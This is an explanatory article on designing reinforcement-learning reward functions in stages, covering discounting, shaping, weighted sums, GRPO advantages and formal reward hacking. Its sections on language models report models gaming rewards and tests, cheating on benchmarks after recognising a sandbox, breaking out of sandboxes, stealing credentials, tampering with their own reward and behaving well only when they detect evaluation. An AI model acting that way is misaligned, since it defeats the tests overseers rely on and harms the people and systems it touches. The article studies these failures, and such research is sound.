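# Building reward functions for reinforcement learning in stages, and when to add complexity

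## What a reward function does and why it is built in stages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent acts in an environment, such as a robot arm moving in a workshop, a program playing a game, or a language model writing an answer. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total. The designer only has to score results, not show the agent the right action, so the method suits problems whose best solution nobody knows, but it also depends heavily on the scoring rule.

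Designers seldom get that rule right on the first try. They often start with a few terms, one for finishing the task and perhaps one or two for cost or safety. They train an agent, watch what it does and then add something: a reward for progress, a schedule, a condition or a hard limit. Any of these can fix one failure and cause another, so much of reward design is deciding which additions are worth making and when.

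### Policy, reward and return

Time runs in steps. At step *t* the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function issues a reward, $R_{t+1}$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a set of probabilities over the actions open to it in each state. Training changes the policy and leaves the reward function alone. What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the attempt, in which later rewards usually count for less:

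$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward matters. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. At 1, all rewards count equally, which is safe only if attempts end, because otherwise the sum can grow without limit.

A delivery robot that carries parcels through a building might receive a reward of 10 for a delivery, −5 for a collision and −0.1 for every second that passes. Each step lasts one second, and each attempt covers one parcel, ending on delivery or after 200 seconds. Without the time penalty or discounting, a delivery after 40 seconds and one after 190 would both return 10, so the reward would not favor the faster delivery.

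A detour takes 70 seconds and touches nothing, while a shortcut takes 25 seconds but clips a trolley in the tenth second. Undiscounted, the detour returns 10 − 7 = 3 and the shortcut 10 − 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so training favours the detour. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the delivery reward counts for less the later it arrives. The detour now returns about −0.05 and the shortcut about 1.07, so training favours the shortcut despite the collision. The rewards and penalties are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is also part of the design, even though it isn't in the list of rewards.

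### The reward and the task metric

The robot's owner cares about whether parcels arrive, not about the robot's return, and might measure success as the share of parcels delivered undamaged within two minutes. This measure is the task metric, and designers keep it separate from the reward they train on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that automate reward design, gives the example of a robot that must lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The training reward adds up terms for reaching, lifting and holding, while the task metric is the share of test attempts with a successful hold.

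Once the two are apart, choosing a reward becomes an optimisation problem in its own right, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, were the first to set out in general form. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the reward design problem is to find

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a given learning procedure produces when it trains in environment $M$ under reward $R$, and $F$ is the designer's measure of that policy. A reward is good if the policy trained on it scores well under $F$, and $R$ need not resemble $F$.

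In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, $F$ itself was not the best choice of $R$. Their agents lived in a six-by-six grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The designers' measure, which they call fitness, rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and let the agents learn for 75,000 steps. Many of these reward functions beat the best one based on fitness alone, and all of those penalized thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. The useful range around that value was narrow, and some reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so heavily that the agents neglected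 to eat.

With unlimited experience, the learning algorithm would have discovered the use of water by itself, since drinking makes eating possible. The penalty reduced how much the agents had to search. The benefit was starker in a second experiment, where food was inside boxes. In one condition, the food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, so for 10,000 steps nothing the agent did could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes, so its agents had already learned to open them when the food appeared.

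These are toy worlds, and an exhaustive search of this sort is infeasible for a real robot, but the experiments show that the best reward depends on the learner as well as the task. The simplest fitness-based rewards, which were positive for eating and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect a quirk of the algorithm, which gave the agent little push to explore when there were no negative rewards.

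### Faithful rewards and learnable ones

A reward given only for deliveries is sparse, so the agent rarely receives it, and an untrained agent may never do so. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explains that an agent that receives no reward cannot update its policy and keeps acting at random until it finds one by chance, and that when a reward comes at the end of a long sequence, the agent has little to indicate which actions led to it. The delivery robot's other reward terms don't help. Before its first delivery, the robot can learn from them mainly to stand still, because standing still for 200 seconds gives an undiscounted return of −20, while wandering about and hitting one wall gives −25.

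A dense reward, one that arrives at most steps, gives the agent frequent feedback to learn from. The designer could reward every metre the robot moves closer to its destination. But the owner wants the job finished, and an agent may find ways to collect these rewards without finishing it, which is one form of reward hacking. An old rule therefore holds that the reward should express what the designer wants and leave the agent to find out how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and never for capturing pieces, or it may capture pieces and lose. The thirst penalty doesn't fit this rule easily, because it rewards a means to the goal and yet improves the final result.

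Roy (2024) writes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward has to let the agent learn efficiently and lead to the behaviour its designer intended, and that these two demands often conflict. Rewards that match the task metric exactly tend to be sparse, so experts often substitute dense ones, as Booth, Knox and colleagues observed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

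How much a sparse reward harms training varies a great deal. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation, using two versions of the reward. One scored the direction and size of each move. The other gave −1 for every step, regardless of the move, and +100 for reaching the target. The constant penalty gives the agent no information about direction, and the paper counts this version as sparse. Over five training runs per version, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but reached the same final performance.

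Language models offer a sharper test, but they need some explanation for readers who know only robots. The policy is the model, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually comes once, after the last token. A standard robot learner trains a second network to predict the return and judges an action by how far the result beats the prediction; that margin is the action's advantage. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with the second network, typically about as large as the model itself. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in the original work), a scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

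$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, and the update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which a program checks each answer and awards 1 or 0. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Omitting the division removes that bias but also gives less weight to the rare correct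 answer to a hard question.

*Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for language-model reasoning, credits comparison within groups with keeping the signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. That can hold only while a group contains both successes and failures. If all eight answers are wrong, all eight advantages are zero. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ran into this limit with a model that solves puzzles by generating video, trained on groups of attempts with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On mazes, a thousand training steps raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. This is unsurprising, because if every attempt had a 2.4% chance of success, about 82% of groups of eight would contain no successes. The paper's remedy was partial credit for getting parts of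 the structure right.

So the same binary reward was adequate for one task and nearly useless for another because the untrained policy succeeded more often on the first. A designer can measure that success rate before adding anything to the reward.

### The design loop

Nobody can solve the reward design problem on paper, so designers approximate a solution by iteration. They propose a reward, train a policy, inspect its behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that this process is nicknamed "graduate student descent". The practice is common. All eight research groups that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had worked by trial and error. Each pass evaluates $F$ for one candidate $R$ and requires a full training run.

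Reading a reward function is a poor way to predict what it will do, so it is hard to avoid training a policy to find out. One run in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used Eureka, a system in which a language model writes rewards as program code, to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. The model wrote eight candidates from the same description, and all eight passed the system's checks. After a million training steps under each, the best candidate's policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst candidate's never succeeded. Eureka kept the best candidate, gave the model figures on how that reward's components for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training, and prompted it for a revision. Further rounds tend to bring smaller improvements. According to the paper, this is because most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust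 the weights.

A designer can revise a reward between training runs or during one. Between runs, the designer discards the old policy and trains a new one from scratch, so the final agent learns from a single reward function. During a run, the reward changes while the policy keeps what it has learned. In one of Devidze's methods, a teacher that already has a good policy for the task designs the rewards once, before training. In another, the teacher examines the learner's current policy every round and picks the rewards that would help it most at that point, since rewards that help early in training may be of little use later.

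Some automated loops start each new run from the best earlier policy, which is called a warm start. These loops revise the reward between runs, but the policy still experiences the revision as a change of reward partway through its training, and it carries over whatever behavior the earlier reward produced. If the fifth version of a reward succeeds after four warm starts, its designer does not yet know whether it would succeed in training a policy from scratch.

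### What designers add, and in what order

A sensible order for the additions runs from those that are easy to inspect to those that are harder:

1. A weighted sum multiplies each reward term by a fixed number and adds the results. The delivery robot has one already, with delivery as the main term and collisions and time as auxiliary terms.
2. Progress rewards, or reward shaping, pay the robot for getting closer to its destination. They answer the problem of deliveries too rare to learn from.
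3. A schedule, or reward curriculum, changes which terms count as training proceeds. The designer might leave out the collision charge until the robot can deliver at all, so that it does not settle for standing still.
4. Context makes a term depend on circumstances. A gate could let a bonus for speed pay only when no person is near.
5. Safeguards limit the damage when the rest is wrong. They include caps on what a term can pay and constraints, which are limits that the policy must respect whatever return it could gain by breaking them.

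This order is a working practice, and no theorem shows that it leads to the best reward. The thirst penalty suggests that the best reward may contain a term few designers would think of early on. The main argument for this order is that it makes problems easier to diagnose. Roy notes that the effects of changing or adding to a reward are hard to foresee, because rewards accumulate over time, discounting distorts them and the components compete. A designer who adds one part at a time at least knows which part to suspect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers some indirect support, as it tested 30 refinements in automated design loops and found that only four clearly helped, most of them simple. However, those refinements concerned the search for rewards, not the terms inside them.

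Some tasks need a different order. A robot that could injure someone needs its safety constraint from the first run. If the starting policy succeeds only 2% of the time, as on FlowFree, tuning the weights of a success-only reward first would waste effort because there are almost no successes for the weights to act on.

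## Reward misspecification and reward hacking

A reward function is misspecified when it favours something other than what the designer wants. Reward hacking can follow if the agent learns behaviour that earns more reward but serves the designer's goal less well. In the delivery robot example, the reward is 10 for a delivery, −5 for a collision and −0.1 for every second.

One possible fault is a missing term, such as one for the parcel's condition, which this reward lacks. If throwing a parcel from the end of the corridor saves four seconds, the robot gains 0.4 in reward, but the owner's task metric falls because it counts only undamaged parcels.

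A wrong weight can do as much harm as a missing term. Without discounting, the careful detour returned 3 and the shortcut with a collision returned 2.5. If the designer had set the collision penalty to 4 instead of 5, the shortcut would have returned 3.5, and training would have favoured hitting the trolley.

The reward may also depend on a proxy for the goal. Suppose a delivery counts as complete when a scale in the robot's tray reads empty. The robot could then earn the reward by tipping the parcel out in the first corridor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites the case of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the learned model that supplied its reward.

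Only the missing term calls for an addition to the reward. A wrong weight needs a different number and a bad measurement needs a better one, and a designer who answers every failure with a new term will often leave the original fault in place. (Terms that are each sound can also combine badly, and a term can pay for a means in place of the end, as with the chess program that captures pieces and loses.)

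### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, the proxy used in training and the true reward, which stands for everything the designer wants. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. Relative to an environment and a set of policies, the pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

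$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

One example of a misspecified reward involves a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward includes only the attic.

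| Policy | Return under the proxy | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Any set that scores higher on this proxy contains at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for losing the kitchen.

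Wrong weights can be harmless or harmful in the same way. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen. Roughly, a designer can leave details out of the proxy if together they matter less than any single detail it includes.

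Even the safe cases become hackable if the robot can act at random. With the proxy that ignores only the kitchen, a policy that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

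Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions by chance), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so in every other case some small shift in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies close to the best possible proxy return are considered. Over a finite set of policies, however, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

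The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because a hackable reward may never be hacked. The definition treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so a pair counts as hackable even when the policy that makes it so scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues give a less strict definition that starts from a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what a designer needs to know, which is whether training will make things worse.

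### Leaving out what the designer values

A hackable reward could go wrong, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective must go wrong. Its theorem is the main theoretical argument against keeping a reward too simple.

In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A resource constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, limits which states are feasible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that can include only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$, and rises with each of those. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without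 limit if none exists.

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

The outcome need not be disastrous when the unmeasured attributes reach their minimum. In the paper's example of a system that recommends content, the four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that these two start at 1 and the others at 7, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system raises the first pair and lowers the second,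 keeping the values within each pair equal. Utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. For most of the first half of this process, an observer would think the proxy was working well.

The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact, which here means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under some further conditions, diminishing returns from each attribute and costs that do not shrink are enough to ensure this. When the compactness condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any unmentioned attribute and any level $u$, however low, optimisation eventually drives utility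 down to $u$ or below if the floor for that attribute is low enough. The theorem also shows that this guarantee of loss fails without compactness.

These assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to an ordinary reward function. Training usually stops long before the agent has optimized the proxy as far as it can. An omitted feature is also at risk only if the agent can gain reward by sacrificing it. For example, the delivery robot's owner may care about the paint on the corridor walls, but the paint is safe if scraping it saves the robot no time.

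The theorem also doesn't show that adding a term to a reward makes it better. It covers every proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, so it still applies when a designer goes from rewarding two of four attributes to rewarding three. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead recommend revising the proxy as the world changes. They prove that a proxy built on the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource improves true utility, but only near the current state, and only if the robot wastes no resources and the functions are suitably smooth. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right pair to reward until all four attributes reach 5, and after that the designer has to stop optimizing or change the objective.

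### What happened as agents grew more capable

The early evidence on this comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards across four simulators: traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's COVID-19 response, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on a separate true reward. The agents were small networks by present standards, but their size varied by two to four orders of magnitude.

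Four of the faulty rewards put the wrong weight on a term. Another four had what Pan and colleagues call an ontological fault, which means they used the wrong quantities to measure a concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One had a fault of scope, because it measured speed only near a junction. These categories don't match the delivery robot's faults exactly, since Pan and colleagues class a missing term for political cost as ontological.

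The true reward fell in five of the nine cases: one of the four with a wrong weight, three of the four with an ontological fault, and the one with a fault of scope. Nine hand-made examples are too few to establish which kind of fault is most dangerous. In four of the five cases, the true reward fell because behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

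The clearest case involves cars joining a highway from a side road. The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration low, but the faulty reward replaced commuting time with average speed. With small networks, a self-driving car merged and slightly slowed the traffic behind it. With larger networks, the car stopped on the side road. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered it, no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

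Other cases are less clear-cut. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before infections were visible, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward included the political damage from restrictions that the public sees no reason for. Someone who didn't share that concern could call it good policy. In Riverraid, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks trained on this reward got higher game scores, so hacking did not grow with size, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and let them survive without moving.

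Longer training could do the same damage as a larger network. Pan and colleagues trained an agent on another Riverraid proxy reward, which penalised jerky movement too lightly. That proxy isn't among the five failures, but as they trained the agent for more steps, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

They also measured the correlation between the faulty and true rewards over 30 attempts by the same policy. In most cases of hacking, it was strongly positive both early in training and at the end. It was negative only in the highway case with average speed. A designer using this correlation as a safety check would usually have approved a reward that later failed.

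### Cheating by language models

Nearly every reward in language-model training is a proxy for the goal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rewards by source: learned models that predict human preferences, rules such as unit tests for code, and scores from another language model acting as a judge. A unit test covers only the cases somebody thought to write, and a preference model can favour an answer that merely looks good.

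Much of the evidence on hacking comes from finished models, and the rates depend heavily on the task. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, models were told to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them to beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, and that the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. The experiment shows that these models would cheat when they could not win honestly, but not how often they cheated at ordinary work.

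*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. The researchers generated a large pool of tasks and ran models on each repeatedly to find the hard ones. On hard problems, frontier models tended to get the answer some other way instead of deriving it, and some did so after recognising that they were in a sandboxed benchmark. Because the study concentrated on hard tasks, it too is a poor guide to how often models do this overall.

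Some reward hacks only exploit a noisy measurement. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model repeatedly running unchanged code to get a lucky timing. The model's working notes included the phrase "same code, lucky measurement".

In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs each model through the same 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

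GPT-6.2 Astra is also among the most capable public models, so greater capability need not bring more cheating. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, because they held the faulty reward fixed as agents became more capable, whereas a laboratory can improve its rewards and monitoring as its models improve. However, the tracker tests behaviour after training, so its results don't measure how much hacking took place during training or what a model learned from it.

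### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers took a model that knew of ways to cheat on coding tasks, either from its prompt or from synthetic documents added to its training data. They trained it by reinforcement learning in the company's own coding environments, where those cheats worked, and then tested it on unrelated questions and situations. Models that had learned to hack also behaved badly on the unrelated tests.

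Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. They made a set of programming problems vulnerable to three known hacks and trained the models with a variant of GRPO, giving a reward of 4 for passing the tests and 1 for using the right format. In one setting, they described the hacks in the prompt and told the model not to use them, but in most runs the models learned to use them anyway. In the other setting, the models got their knowledge of the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and only the two Olmo models learned to hack.

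The effects on broader misalignment were uneven. In the document setting, the overall misalignment score was 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs of the smaller Olmo model, and 6.3% and 5.7% for the larger one. Much of this came from a single test, Frame Colleague, on which the rate reached 65%. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model scored significantly higher than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, whose comparison model had also become more misaligned. The documents alone raised two models' scores before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers combined documents and prompts, the largest model learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell.

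Other evidence on whether reward hacking spreads into broader misalignment is mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose at about the time a model began to hack, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned the runs to hack or not. But models that hacked under prompts presenting it as acceptable showed much less spread, which suggests that the spread depends partly on how the model interprets its hacking. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned some hacks but showed no broad misalignment in the researchers' tests. However, successful hacking remained very rare throughout training, so the model had little to generalise from.

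The largest experiment is Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for a training run without the usual efforts to prevent hacking. In simulated security tasks, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader rewarded such advice. The checkpoint it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks.

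The model still appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. The study shows that training of this kind can produce severe misconduct in a frontier-sized model. However, comparing the model with its starting checkpoint doesn't separate the effect of hacking from the other effects of so much reinforcement learning. A better control would be a model trained for just as long in environments without loopholes, like the comparison models of Golechha and colleagues.

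Good behaviour on tests is weak evidence that a model is free of this problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different synthetic documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while the developer prefers the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies use the style, which they call the grader gap, shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's.

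In a training run of o3 without safety training, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps for other authorities stayed fairly flat. In an open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, the grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The honesty of a late o3 checkpoint also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or dishonesty. Such a model could score well on a test for cheating because it recognised the test. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found.

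### Why a rising training reward can't reveal the fault

All of these studies needed a measure of success other than the reward. Training logs of the reward would not have been enough, because the reward function was faulty.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) separates the two measures by design. The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 programming tasks. A leaky evaluator, which certain tricks could fool, supplied the training reward, together with a small check on format. A strict evaluator audited the same submissions and had no influence on training. If the leaky evaluator accepts everything that the strict one accepts, the pass rates are related by

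$$\rho_{\text{leaky}} = \rho_{\text{strict}} + h$$

where $h$ is the share of submissions that pass only by fooling the leaky evaluator. The training reward contains the sum and nothing about its parts. Suppose the leaky pass rate rises from 30% to 80%. The model may have learned to solve another half of the problems. Or its rate of real solutions may have dropped from 30% to 20% while $h$ went from zero to 60%. The reward curve is the same in both cases.

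The learning algorithm reinforces a hack as strongly as a real solution if both earn the same reward. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight answers, one solves the problem, one tampers with the tests and six fail. The two that pass receive the same positive advantage, so the update makes both kinds of answer more likely. If tampering works on every problem and honest solutions work only on the easy ones, tampering will be reinforced more often.

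A proxy reward can agree with the task metric early in training and diverge from it later. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who saw them agree at step 100 and then tracked only the proxy would have missed the collapse.

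## Starting with a weighted sum of a few terms

The simplest way to reward several things at once is a weighted sum, in which each term $r_i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i$$

For the delivery robot, $r_1$ equals 1 on the step that completes a delivery, $r_2$ equals 1 on a step with a collision, and $r_3$ equals 1 on every one-second step. Their weights are 10, −5 and −0.1.

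The weights determine how much of one term offsets another. Without discounting, one collision lowers the return as much as 50 seconds of delay, and one delivery offsets two collisions or 100 seconds of delay. Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy has the highest return. Multiplying all three weights by 10 multiplies every return by 10 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, although some learning algorithms train less smoothly when rewards are very large or very small.

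Exchange rates are easier to check than raw weights. The robot's owner probably has no opinion on whether a collision should score −5, but can say whether avoiding one is worth a 50-second wait. The rates also show why the detour beat the shortcut when there was no discounting. The shortcut saved 45 seconds, but its collision counted as much as a 50-second delay.

A weighted sum gives each term a fixed weight, so if one term counts collisions, the tenth is penalized no more than the first, and brushing a wall is penalized as much as hitting someone's leg. The designer can penalize walls and people differently by giving each its own collision term and weight. But if no saving of time could justify hitting a person, no weight is right, and the robot needs a constraint instead.

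### Scale and variance

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its term. If the robot's clock counted minutes instead of seconds, a weight of −0.1 would make one collision as bad as 50 minutes of delay. Units are easy to overlook with language models, whose reward terms often come from unrelated scorers. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call outside software tools, with one score for the correctness of the call and another for the format of the answer. Correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format was either 0 or 1, so with equal weights, correctness could change the total reward by 6 points and format by only 1.

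Two terms with the same range can still differ in influence, because training responds to differences between attempts. In GRPO, a term on which all the answers in a group score the same has no effect on the update, whatever its weight, and a term whose scores vary widely has a large effect. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the size of this effect for very large groups. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of term $i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total, the correlation between the term and the advantage is

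$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma_i \, \sigma}$$

When the terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the total is its standard deviation divided by the total's, $\sigma_i / \sigma$. In one of the paper's examples, two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the first reward has almost no effect on the update.

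The same thing happened when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In the training run for which they plotted the spread, the readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores throughout. Trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It did this by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it wrote only simple English sentences, which the readability formula scored as high as 0.99. A separate language-model judge preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. But the judge preferred the trained version of another model, Sarashina, 66% of the time, even though its accuracy score had also dropped.

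A term's variance also depends on what the policy can currently do, so a fixed weight has different effects at different points in the same run. If a term pays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a model that solves 2% of its problems and keeps half of its answers short, the standard deviation is 0.14 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity. If the two are independent and have equal weights, brevity has about 3.6 times as much influence on the update. Once nearly every answer is short, brevity's variance and influence shrink.

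GRPO adds a complication because it sums the terms before standardising them. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one answer totals 0 and the other 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, so an answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns only one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that the update depends only on the totals, not on how the terms made them up.

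The usual remedy, used by Liu and colleagues and by Ichihara and colleagues, is to standardise each term separately within the group and then add the results. In the example with two answers, the advantages become ±1.41 when one answer scores higher on both terms. On tool calling, averaged over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, separate standardisation raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Omitting the division by the standard deviation did much worse, because the model never learned the format.

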